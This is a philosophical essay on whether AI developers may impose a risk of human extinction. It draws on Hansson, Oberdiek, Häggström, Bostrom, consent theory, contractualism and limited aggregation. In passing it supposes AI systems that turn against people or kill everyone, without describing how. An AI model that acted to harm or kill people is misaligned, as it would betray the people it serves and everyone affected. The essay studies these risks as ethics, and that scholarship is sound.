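1. the benefits, to anyone at all, outweigh the risk (but then A may endanger B purely for someone else's gain);
2. the benefits to B outweigh the risk (but then B could stop almost all driving, since strangers' journeys are no use to her);
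3. the benefits to B outweigh the risk, or B and others share the same risk under an arrangement that benefits her (which allows driving, but only allows people to exchange like for like);
4. the risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to B's advantage;
5. that system is also equitable.

Rule 4 allows more complicated exchanges. For example, B might put up with fumes from a factory whose product she never uses, while people elsewhere put up with fumes from a factory whose product she does use. Hansson adds an equity requirement because a society could otherwise leave all its dangerous work to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

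The risk of extinction from AI is equal in one respect, since an AI that killed everyone would kill its developers too. The advantages are less equal, because someone dying of cancer might gain decades of life, while a healthy child has decades to lose and less need of a quick cure. However large the total benefits, Hansson's criterion requires that the system work to the child's advantage as well, and that she receive a fair share of what it produces.

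The criterion is therefore not a threshold in the usual sense, because no amount of good for other people can make up for a bad bargain for B. There may still be room for a threshold in unusual cases. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, an earlier talk, Hansson (2000) held that others should override B's right only in her own interest, "barring exceptional cases", but he didn't say which cases those were. A defender of AI could argue that ending most disease is one of them, and an opponent could argue the same about preventing extinction.

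In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that even a risk that never leads to harm is objectionable because it reduces a person's autonomy. A hidden trap takes away the option of stepping safely in a certain place, even if the person never goes there. In a review of the book for Jotwell, Kenneth Simons counters with the example of a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. It makes none of the patient's choices riskier than another, but the patient clearly has a complaint. AI is much more like the sponge than the trap, because most people can do nothing to make themselves safer from it. They would object to the prospect of dying rather than to the loss of a safe option.

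Oberdiek's test for which risks are permissible depends little on the trap. A risk is permissible if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it, given what that person stands to gain and lose. He also rejects the distinction between infringing and violating a right. On this view, if developers can justify the risk to each person, they infringe no one's right, and there is nothing for a threshold to override.

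### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025) applies the ethics of risk to AI companies in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse, of course. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. He lists three differences:

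- In the taxi we know the probability of disaster, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model.
- The taxi could save five minutes and kill four people. GPT-5 could do far more good, but could also kill eight billion people and destroy the rest of the biosphere.
- The driver asks the passengers for permission, while Altman has asked almost nobody.

Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The lack of permission plainly does. The uncertainty could strengthen or weaken the duty, since the true risk might be far below 1%, but Häggström reasonably puts the burden on developers to show before release that the risk is small. The difference in stakes is the least convincing reason, because the benefits grow along with the harms. If everyone in the taxi were dying and the only hospital were on the other side, jumping the canal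 might be sensible.

The taxi case doesn't show that there is a constraint against imposing risk, either. A 1% chance of four deaths is much worse than a five-minute delay, so a consequentialist would refuse too. A better test is a case where imposing the risk would do more good than harm. In Hansson's example, gas is leaking in a factory, and the only competent repairman has a 90% chance of dying if he goes in. The alternative is to vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Sending him in leads to 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, but Hansson thinks that a rational person might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. That is some evidence for a constraint against concentrating a risk on one person, but the risk from AI falls on everyone, like the risk from the vented gas.

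OpenAI released GPT-5 that month without a catastrophe, but that doesn't prove the decision was right, just as the engineer isn't vindicated because the bridge held. Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in 1945, as a precedent. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, but in a report dated 1946 they still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The people who went ahead with the test did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

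### Whether driving is any different

Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a deontologist could hardly oppose AI "without hypocrisy". Building it only makes deaths possible, and everyday activities do that too. We might run someone over on the way to work, give a friend the flu, or even, by playing outside, catch a disease that wipes out humanity. Decker concludes that risking other people's lives can't be wrong in itself, and that anyone who starts arguing about the numbers has already accepted consequentialist reasoning.

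He is right that the existence of a risk isn't enough to show that a constraint is broken. Häggström agrees, and suspects that crossing a street has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. But arguing about numbers doesn't make someone a consequentialist, because a threshold deontologist also has to count lives to know whether the threshold has been reached, and still requires much more than a net gain to justify breaking a constraint.

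The simplest difference between AI and driving is the size of the risk. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* reports the common intuition that it is unacceptable to drive with a one-in-ten chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is one in a billion. Häggström puts the current risk from AI well into double-digit percentages, which would make it much closer to the one-in-ten case. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks the risk from AI is tiny. The comparison also depends on whether we consider single acts or their combined risk. A single journey is very safe, but driving as a whole is certain to kill people every year. Häggström points out that the risks from AI releases add up too. If each release had a 2% chance of ending humanity, we would more likely than not be extinct after thirty-five.

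Reciprocity also distinguishes driving from AI development, though less clearly. Drivers endanger one another on roughly equal terms, while most people impose no comparable risk on AI companies. But some pedestrians never drive, as Simons notes. Oberdiek answers that even people who take no part in a risky practice benefit from other activities with the same risk profile. Amish farmers may have no use for cars, for example, but they probably rely on something about as dangerous. AI developers cannot give this answer, because it is hard to name another activity that might kill everyone and from which we all benefit.

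Decker's objection is strongest on shared benefits. A stranger's car journey does nothing for the pedestrian it endangers, whereas a cure for cancer from AI might save her life. If the cures reached nearly everyone, AI would benefit the people it endangers more than much ordinary driving does.

The reply that safer alternatives are available is stronger, because it works even if the benefits are as large and widely shared as Decker hopes. Speed limits and seat belts remove some of the danger of driving while keeping most of the benefit, and a driver who ignores them can't defend himself by pointing out that all driving is risky. Decker compares building AI with stopping it entirely, and he accepts that some amount of safety is good. His argument therefore leaves open whether developers may go ahead now if waiting a few years would make AI much safer. The reply depends on the delay reducing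 the risk, which it might not if rivals carried on.

### A developer who expects a good outcome

The heads of the leading companies can't claim they never heard of the danger. Häggström notes that in 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", while Dario Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25%. But someone who believes the risk is 10% may still sincerely expect things to go well.

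Suppose first that a developer sincerely believes the risk is one in a million, when the evidence supports one in ten. The developer intends no harm, so under the doctrine of double effect the only remaining question is whether the benefits justify the risk. On a view that Simons attributes to Thomson, what a person ought to do depends on the actual facts, so if the AI is safe, the developer's carelessness breaks no duty. Oberdiek rejects this view and asks what a reasonable person would believe after investigating with proper care. He adds that agents should describe a risk in its gravest form. Simons finds this requirement unclear, but it applies fairly naturally here. A new AI system looks harmless when described as one more software release, but it has no safety record when described as the first machine able to outwit everyone. The developer should use the second description, and would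 then find it hard to justify a figure of one in a million.

A more candid developer accepts that the risk is one in ten and builds the system anyway for its benefits. On McCarthy's account, this infringes everyone's rights but may be permissible if the reasons are strong enough. Smith would ask whether extinction would be a normal result of what the developer is doing, which doesn't depend on the developer's optimism. Hansson and Oberdiek would want a justification that the developer could give to each person separately. A healthy twenty-year-old might be unmoved by how many other people AI would cure, and on their accounts it is not enough to tell her that the total benefit is very large.

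## Consent and the comparison with risky surgery

If the healthy twenty-year-old had agreed to the risk, a developer would not need to justify it to her, just as a boxer does not need to justify hitting an opponent who agreed to the match. If everyone alive consented to superintelligence, its developers would not be overriding anyone's rights. But the developers have asked almost nobody, so anyone who defends going ahead now needs a substitute for people's consent.

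### The patient with heart disease

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. A bypass operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. Some writers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have instead compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this comparison is wrong because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas everyone now alive is going to die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he hopes superintelligence would prevent most of these deaths.

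He is right that a world without superintelligence isn't safe. The comparison with surgery also makes the gamble look morally better, because a heart patient takes the risk for his own benefit, unlike the victim in the transplant case.

Whether the heart patient should have the operation depends, as Bostrom says, on his tolerance for risk, how much he cares about the distant future, whether a more skilful surgeon might become available, and how much better his life would be afterwards. Two patients with the same disease could reasonably make different choices. That causes no difficulty in a hospital, because each decides for himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that the consent requirement lets a single non-expert veto some treatments, even if many expert physicians disagree. Even if a surgeon is right that an operation would add ten years to a patient's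 expected life, she may not operate if he refuses.

Building superintelligence is more like a single operation on eight billion patients. If it goes wrong, it kills those who refused along with those who agreed. According to the encyclopedia entry, Plato used medicine to attack democracy, arguing that just as a sick man must go to a physician, a man who wants to be governed must go to someone able to govern. Most people now reject both Plato's politics and his medical ethics. Bostrom does not propose that experts should decide for everyone, but his comparison with surgery would support building superintelligence without people's consent only if we shared Plato's view of patients.

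Doctors sometimes operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and will soon die, because they assume he would want to be saved. Most people, though, can be asked whether they accept the risk from AI. Asking them would take time, and if superintelligence could prevent every death, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million avoidable deaths. But developers need time to build the system anyway, and people could debate the risk in the meantime.

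### Asking eight billion people

Häggström first says that it seems immoral for Sam Altman to risk Häggström's life without his informed consent. Following Hansson (2006), he then finds that informed consent, an idea from medicine, is hard to extend to large engineering projects. If everyone affected has a veto, a single objector can stop a railway or a power station, and hardly any large project could go ahead. Without a veto, some people will bear risks they never agreed to, and Hansson thinks we shouldn't call this informed consent. Some of the world's eight billion people would certainly refuse superintelligence, so giving each person a veto would amount to banning it.

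Hansson's more important objection was that under informed consent, people accept or refuse a finished proposal, when they should have helped work out the alternatives. Many people who would refuse superintelligence next year might agree to slower development, or to less general systems designed for medicine. A yes-or-no vote on the companies' present plans would not reveal this.

Häggström suggests that the closest precedent in the literature is geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to counter climate change. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* distinguishes several meanings of consent to such a project. The simplest is explicit consent, where each person actually agrees. Nobody could collect it from everyone affected, least of all from future generations. It is also unclear how consent could be informed when scientists are deeply uncertain, or voluntary when nobody can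 opt out. These problems also apply to consent to the risks of AI.

People might instead consent to a technology implicitly, if they already accept another that is about as risky. Wong doubts that we can measure risks well enough to make such comparisons, and notes that those who did the measuring would be deciding for everyone else. There may be no such technology to compare AI with, since people have not accepted any other technology with a sizeable chance of killing everyone.

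Collective consent is more promising. *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* notes that public health measures usually apply to whole groups, including people who disagree, and that members can't opt out. Häggström wants something similar for AI, which he thinks would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood the subject. In *Full speed ahead*, he accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would go too far, but asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

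It is unclear what a majority's consent would achieve, because people can waive only their own rights. If 70% of the world agreed to superintelligence, the other 30%, about 2.4 billion people, would still face the risk against their will. Developers would be overriding fewer people's rights, but they would still need to justify doing so. Wong distinguishes two reasons for seeking consent. One is to make a decision legitimate, which a fair vote might do. The other is to justify imposing a danger on particular people. Those who lost the vote could accept that it was fair and still ask what justifies risking their lives.

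A threshold deontologist could answer them that enough is at stake. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) take a similar position on solar geoengineering, arguing that the consent of states and their citizens is not absolute and that others can override it. For AI, this again raises the question of how much good would be enough.

The kind of consent people demand also depends on their politics. Wong argues that those who insist on explicit consent tend to assume a participatory model of democracy, in which everyone affected takes part in the decision. Others may accept a decision by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect people's moral rights. AI companies would find even this less demanding standard hard to meet, because most of the people at risk have no vote in the countries where the companies operate.

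### What people would agree to

Hypothetical consent is the easiest kind to obtain because it doesn't require asking anyone. A decision meets this standard if people would agree to it under suitable conditions, such as being rational and well informed. Hypothetical consent also fits Bostrom's comparison best, since his models are about what would serve people's interests, whether or not they realize it.

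The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted in 1975 that such consent could bind anyone, since the people concerned have not actually agreed to anything. Wong adds that if the authority really comes from the values that would lead people to agree, we could appeal directly to those values instead of to consent. People also disagree about what makes a life good. Someone who thinks death gives life its shape may not want to live for a thousand years, and it isn't clear that better information would change her mind.

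Some evidence suggests that people are bad at guessing what others would choose. Bostrom cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most, and the people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated the patients' reluctance. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value living longer, which supports his view that they would gain a great deal from superintelligence. But people who won't give up more than a month of a year in poor health might also be unwilling to bet all their remaining time. The researchers didn't ask about gambles, so the study can't show whether the patients would take one. It does give us a reason to ask the old and the sick before assuming that they favour developing superintelligence quickly.

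### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

The strongest argument for going ahead without actual consent comes from contractualism, which judges an act by whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle permitting it, as Oberdiek does for risks. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the theory, judged principles by what actually happens to people under them. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging them by each person's prospects in advance, a view called *ex ante* contractualism. *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, which criticizes the view, describes it as requiring us to satisfy the strongest individual claim, where a claim's strength depends on how much a policy would be worth, on average, to the person making it.

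Suppose a disease kills one child in a thousand, and a vaccine would prevent it but kill one child in a million. If a million children receive the vaccine, it will kill about one of them and save about a thousand. We can justify the vaccine without adding up these lives, because it improves each child's own chance of survival.

A developer could make the same argument to the twenty-year-old. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, superintelligence would lengthen the average person's expected life even if the risk of extinction were 97%. If so, the gamble is good for her too, and the developer doesn't have to tell her that other people's cures outweigh her death. This answers Nozick's complaint about sacrificing one person for another much better than an appeal to the total benefit would.

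#### People with different prospects

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs between people. Those who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Age would matter little if the only choice were to launch now or never, because even someone with sixty years left would gain on average from a 95% risk of death if success brought 1,400 years of life. A 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth seventy years on average. Age matters much more when it is possible to wait.

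Suppose that launching now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that ten years of safety research would reduce this to 5%. A woman of 85 has a 30% chance of living another ten years, and a boy of 15 is almost certain to. Their chances of surviving to enjoy the benefits would be roughly:

| | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 85 | 80% | 29% |
| Boy of 15 | 80% | 95% |

Waiting lowers her chances by about fifty percentage points and raises his by about fifteen, so she has the stronger claim. If only the strongest individual claim matters, developers should launch now even if she is the only person her age and there are billions of teenagers, which seems absurd. A deontologist could reply that the boy's claim should count for several times as much as hers, because his is a claim not to be killed and hers is a claim to be rescued. This is plausible, but it brings back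 the multiplier that the appeal to everyone's prospects was supposed to make unnecessary.

People also differ in their attitudes to risk. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. His models can include some risk aversion, but a single level applied to everyone will understate the caution of the most cautious people, who are the most likely to object.

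Attachments to other people cause a similar difficulty. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, while a young man might want an earlier one for the sake of his parents. Bostrom thinks these concerns might roughly cancel out across the population. Even if they do, a justification meant to satisfy each person separately can't use the young man's preference to offset the grandmother's. Häggström adds that he cares about future generations, whom Bostrom's analysis leaves out.

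#### When the gamble goes wrong

If we judge complaints by outcomes instead, good odds beforehand don't weaken the complaint of a person whom AI kills. The usual objection is that this standard would forbid far too much. It would forbid building a bridge, for example, because construction may kill a worker, whose loss is far greater than any driver's gain from a shorter journey. AI is easier to justify than the bridge by this standard, because someone who dies of a disease that AI would have cured loses just as much as someone whom AI kills. Judging by outcomes therefore doesn't rule out building AI, unless we also give extra weight to complaints about being killed.

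The two approaches differ most clearly when a disaster kills only some people. Bostrom says in a footnote that his figure for the risk could more generally stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. An AI with a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of curing everyone gives each person the same prospects as one that is certain to kill a random tenth of humanity, 800 million people, and cure the rest. A contractualist who looks only at prospects therefore has to treat the two AIs alike. But the second AI is much more like the surgeon who kills one patient to save five, since the survivors would owe their long lives to a system that was certain to kill the others. Even if the first AI is worse overall because it might end humanity, the second is objectionable in a way that a contractualist who looks only at prospects would miss.

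Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that judging a plan by people's prospects gives weight to irrelevant information about their identities. If developers knew that their system would destroy one particular town, its residents would have terrible prospects and could reject the plan. If the developers knew only that it would destroy some town, everyone's prospects might be good enough to justify the plan, although just as many people would die. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that people suffer and the risks they have to live with. On that view, people exposed to the risk might have a complaint even if superintelligence turned out well.

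*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* suggests discounting a person's complaint only by the objective chance of harm, not by uncertainty that comes from our own ignorance. When someone is about to toss a coin, it has an objective chance of landing heads. Once it has landed under a cloth, the result is settled, and even odds reflect only our ignorance of it. Much of the risk from AI may be like the covered coin. Whether a system will turn against people could depend on how its developers trained it, which is a settled fact by the time they release it. If the system is in fact dangerous, everyone's complaint against its release would then be close to full strength, however low the developers' estimate of the risk. But developers who can't tell whether the system is dangerous would find this hard to use as a guide.

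#### Imposing a good bargain

Even if these difficulties can be solved and the gamble is in everyone's interest, it doesn't follow that developers may impose it. If a financial adviser moves your savings into a better fund without asking, you can object even if you make money, because the savings were yours. The heart surgeon wrongs a patient by operating after the patient has refused, even if the operation succeeds. People's lives seem at least as much their own as their savings, so showing the twenty-year-old that the gamble is good for her doesn't show that she has waived any of her rights.

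A contractualist might answer that nobody asks for our individual consent to vaccines in general use, bridges or air traffic either, and that society could not function otherwise. This is a reasonable defence of small risks under laws that voters can change, but it is much less convincing for a risk of several per cent that a few companies impose on the whole world and that nobody could reverse. At most, the benefit to a person might lower the threshold for overriding her right, since the developer would not be sacrificing her for others.

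### Polls and the 2025 Statement

Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent", which he takes to suggest a shockingly elitist mindset. This is a little harsh, since Bostrom asks which launch date would be best for people and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But consent is central to surgery, so it is odd to build a paper around a comparison with surgery and leave consent out.

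Häggström also doubts that ordinary people want what Bostrom's models recommend. He expects that the average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. One could reply that people are confused about their true preferences. Häggström calls this paternalism, which he doesn't always oppose, but he does oppose it when it might kill everyone.

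His prediction is a guess, but there is some evidence about public opinion. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Scientific agreement alone would therefore not be enough to lift the ban. The Statement doesn't specify how large a majority would count as strong support, or whether it would have to be worldwide.

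The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates. The coalition is unusually broad, but people who disagree with a petition don't sign it, so the total is little evidence of what the public as a whole thinks.

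A poll that the institute released with the Statement is better evidence. A comment under *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post by plex (2025), reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes the 64% as agreeing with the Statement. This is slightly too strong, because the Statement also requires public support and the poll result is only about safety.

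If these figures are roughly right, developers can't claim majority consent for their present course. But the figures don't show that most people would refuse every gamble. Someone who wants proof of safety first hasn't said what risk she would accept in return for a cure for her own cancer, or how her answer would change if she expected to die before the proof arrived. To test Häggström's guess, pollsters would have to describe the possible benefits as fully as the danger and ask people what chance of everyone's death they would accept.

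## Which benefits can be added up towards a threshold

Most people have not consented to the risk from AI, so developers need enough good at stake to override those people's rights. Adding up every benefit to every person, however small, is the quickest way to reach an enormous total. An AI that saved eight billion people an hour of housework each would save more than 900,000 years altogether. But nobody may kill a stranger to get out of an hour's housework, and it isn't obvious that the killing becomes permissible if it spares eight billion people an hour each.

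### Lives, headaches and the World Cup

The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that the number of people saved doesn't matter in itself. Suppose you have a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give each of them the same chance of survival. He didn't think five deaths were a worse loss than one, because no single person suffers five deaths. Nozick had argued from the separateness of persons against sacrificing one person for others, and Taurek applied a similar thought to rescues, where the agent sacrifices nobody.

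The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if deaths don't add up, saving a net four lives is no reason to divert the trolley away from the five workers and towards the one. If it were heading for the one instead, the loss of four more lives would be no reason against diverting it towards the five. A threshold deontologist can't accept this, because no number of lives would reach the threshold. *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, a blog post, argues against Taurek that anyone who thinks badness matters only when it all falls within one life is refusing to care about more than one person at once. This seems right about deaths, but it doesn't follow that we should add up everything.

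T. M. Scanlon's transmitter-room case, from 1998, is the standard reason to doubt that small benefits to many people can be added up towards a threshold. Jones works at a television station, where equipment has fallen on his arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. The station can either interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes to free him or leave him there for an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks the station must free him at once, however many people are watching. Simons (2008) discusses a version in which a technician will die unless the station interrupts a broadcast to a billion viewers. If we simply add up benefits and burdens, the viewers' tiny losses outweigh the technician's life, and the station should let him die. The legal scholar Gregory Keating replies that disappointment is not morally comparable to death, even when a vast number of people are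 disappointed.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion that Keating rejects. Alastair Norcross argues that enough headaches can outweigh a human life, and Schönherr thinks we have some reason to agree if the best arguments against this fail. The usual argument is that enough cases of paralysis outweigh a death, enough lost arms outweigh those cases of paralysis, and so on down to headaches. If each step is sound and we can join the steps, enough headaches outweigh a death.

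Tomlin (2017) replies in *On Limited Aggregation* that we can't always join such steps together, at least when we are choosing whom to help. Even a utilitarian might have to give a prize to A over B and to B over C, but to C over A, because C would be miserable at losing to A in particular. The reply is weaker when we are comparing outcomes, because it is hard to deny that if one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is worse than the third.

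### Limited aggregation

Many people think we should save a large enough number of people from paralysis rather than one person from death, but should save one person from death rather than any number from a mild headache. Limited aggregation is an attempt to hold both views by adding up harms or benefits against a person's claim only if each is serious enough to compare with it.

The American philosopher Frances Kamm defended an early version. She holds that each of us has a duty to put up with a sore throat if that would save someone's life. Since this is true of every person with a sore throat, no number of sore throats can outweigh a life. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed the idea into a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims:

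1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if the agent cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off the person would be without the gain.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The agent should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

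To find out whether a claim is relevant, we imagine being the person who has it. Morality lets her care more about herself than about a stranger, but only up to a point. If she would be morally required to give up her own claim to save the stranger's life, then even from her own point of view the stranger comes first, and her claim is not relevant. Someone facing paraplegia would be permitted to save herself instead, so her claim is relevant, and whom we should help depends on how many people have each claim.

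Kamm has also suggested that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia could not jointly outweigh one death. Voorhoeve replies in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do* that this is absurd, and that Kamm's own argument does not support it, because nobody has a duty to accept paraplegia to save a stranger. If Kamm is right, using AI to cure disabilities would count for nothing against the risk of killing people.

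In 2006, a Dutch advisory council tried to apply a filter of this kind by proposing that the state should not pay to treat any condition that deprives a patient of less than a tenth of a year of healthy life per year. Voorhoeve (2020), in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives*, defends the general idea but thinks the council should have measured the loss over a whole life. A patient with a condition slightly below the limit from the age of 20 to 80 would lose more than five healthy years, and nobody has to give up that much to save a stranger. He tentatively suggests that about four months of healthy life is the smallest loss that is relevant when weighed against a young person's death.

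Voorhoeve admits that the evidence that people think this way is mixed. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and academics, 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a young adult's life but that no number of headaches could. The respondents had chosen to take part, so they were probably unusually interested in the subject. From a survey of 827 members of the public, he infers that about a fifth would cure ten people of quadriplegia before any number of people with a paralysed foot, but would stop prioritising the ten if enough people had paraplegia instead. Support for limited aggregation is probably higher than this, because a paralysed foot is much more serious than a headache.

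The economist and philosopher John Broome objects that hospitals already act as if headaches add up. They hand out painkillers with money that could have cured a few people of severe illnesses, and nobody complains. Voorhoeve answers that comfortable patients are easier to treat, and that some usually minor ailments are serious for a few patients. For example, a fungal toenail infection occasionally leads to a dangerous infection, and treating everyone may be the cheapest way to protect those few. On this view, we should look at how much each person gains, including in unusual cases, rather than the average gain.

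### When the filter gives inconsistent answers

In 2018 Joe Horton presented what he called a "fatal dilemma" for limited aggregation. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, illustrates it with two hospital wards. Ward A has one dying patient, Ward B has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger, and we can treat only one ward. The loss of a finger is not relevant when a life is at stake, so we choose Ward A. Then a hundred people facing paraplegia arrive in Ward A, and five people who will each lose a limb arrive in Ward B.

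Suppose that four lost limbs weigh as much as a death, and four lost fingers as much as a case of paraplegia. The five lost limbs in Ward B then outweigh the death in Ward A. Lost fingers are relevant to paraplegia, so the 1,000 lost fingers in Ward B also outweigh the hundred cases of paraplegia in Ward A. We would therefore switch to Ward B, even though the new arrivals in Ward A were more numerous and in greater need.

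Hart agrees that any view with this result is hopeless, but a limited aggregationist can avoid it by staying with Ward A, and then faces the other half of the dilemma. Had the two pairs of groups been in separate hospitals, we would have saved the five limbs over the life and the 1,000 fingers over the hundred cases of paraplegia. When administrators merge the wards, we instead save the two groups that would have lost. Hart thinks that every version of limited aggregation has this reversal, but that it is tolerable. A football team can lose even if each of its players is better than his opposite number, because players affect one another. Similarly, the dying patient affects whether the fingers count. This is a fair reply, since the point of limited aggregation is that the weight of a small loss depends on what else is at stake.

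Tomlin raises a different problem, that "the strongest competing claim" is ambiguous when each side contains a mixture of claims. Suppose we can save either a group in which some people face death and others mild impairment, or a group facing severe impairment. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. The claims of the people facing mild impairment count if we compare them with the other group's claims, but not if we compare them with the claims of the people facing death in their own group. He argues that both readings lead to unacceptable results.

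Tomlin's problem mostly doesn't arise in the choice about AI, because people face death on both sides. Some will die of diseases that AI might have cured, and others might die because of AI. On either reading, a small convenience therefore competes with claims to avoid death, and doesn't count. Kamm thinks that a sore throat should not even break a tie between two deaths. If she is right, convenience couldn't decide the choice even if the lives at stake on each side were equal.

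Risk raises a further problem for limits on aggregation. Suppose a headache pill has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing whoever takes it. It seems sensible for each person to take the pill, but if eight billion people do, about eight of them will die so that the rest can avoid a headache. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses risk to argue that no adequate version of limited aggregation is possible. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same puzzles arise without risk and depend on doubtful principles about series of choices. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, makes a more practical objection. Almost everything we do imposes some risk on others, and she thinks we can regulate such conduct only by letting small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one.

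Fried's objection is strong for driving and most other ordinary risks, but it helps AI developers much less. People take the pill because the danger is tiny, but hardly anyone would accept a 10% chance of death to cure a headache or become slightly richer. Small gains can justify only small risks, even when the same person receives the gain and bears the risk.

A fixed filter could also avoid the inconsistencies. *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) separates serious claims from minor ones by whether they concern the fundamental conditions of a good life, instead of comparing each claim with its strongest competitor. For AI, this would give similar results to Voorhoeve's test, since enough food and reasonable health are plausibly among those conditions and a better phone is not.

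### From saving people to killing them

Limited aggregation is mainly a view about whom to help. Tomlin notes that even if we ought to save a large group rather than one person, it doesn't follow that we may kill the one to save the group. A threshold deontologist therefore needs to leave out gains that are too small to count, and then ask whether the remaining gains reach the threshold.

Let *gᵢ* be what person *i* gains and *r* the smallest gain that counts. Then:

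- *b* is the sum of *gᵢ* over everyone for whom *gᵢ* ≥ *r*;
- the act is permissible only if *b* ≥ *m* × *h*.

Full aggregation is the special case in which *r* is zero. Samantha Brennan's account of rights uses a similar filter by requiring each person to have a minimum amount at stake.

Brennan might also require somebody to stand to lose as much as the victim. Under the Dutch council's formula, curing twelve 20-year-olds of paraplegia would take priority over saving one 20-year-old's life. If killing weighs fifty times as much as failing to save, curing 600 would then be enough to justify killing someone. Many people who accept the first judgement would reject the second. The extra requirement would let Brennan reject it too, because none of the 600 would lose as much as the person killed. But an AI that prevented even one comparable death would meet this requirement, and the developer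 could then add in the cures for paraplegia. For AI, the requirement therefore matters much less than where Brennan sets the minimum.

### What AI might provide

With Voorhoeve's suggestion of about four months of healthy life as the filter, the main gains that people expect from AI come out as follows:

| Gain | Typical size for one person | Does it count against a death? |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing an early death | Years or decades | Yes |
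| Adding decades to a long life | Decades | Yes, perhaps with less weight |
| Curing a serious illness | Months or years of health | Usually, but not on Kamm's stricter view |
| Higher consumption | Anything from a small treat to survival | Only where it makes a large difference to someone |
| Convenience | Hours or days | No |

Higher consumption is the hardest benefit to classify, because the same amount of money can buy a rich family a better holiday and a poor family clean water. Suppose an AI system would make everyone slightly richer, a gain worth as much to each person as one extra week of healthy life. It would also certainly kill 50,000 people, each of whom would otherwise have had fifty more healthy years.

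On full aggregation, eight billion weeks add up to about 153 million years, roughly sixty times what 50,000 victims would lose. If *m* is 50, the benefits exceed the threshold and the developer may release the system. On limited aggregation, a week is far less than four months, so none of the gains count and *b* is zero. The developer may not release the system even if it would kill only one person. This is the World Cup case on a larger scale, and limited aggregation gives the more plausible answer.

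Suppose instead that 153 million people in extreme poverty each gained one of the 153 million years. Every gain would pass the filter, and the release would be permissible on both views. If developers want to count economic growth towards a threshold, they have to show who would receive it. An estimate of how much richer the world would be on average is not enough, for the same reason that Voorhoeve considers more than the typical effect of a toenail infection.

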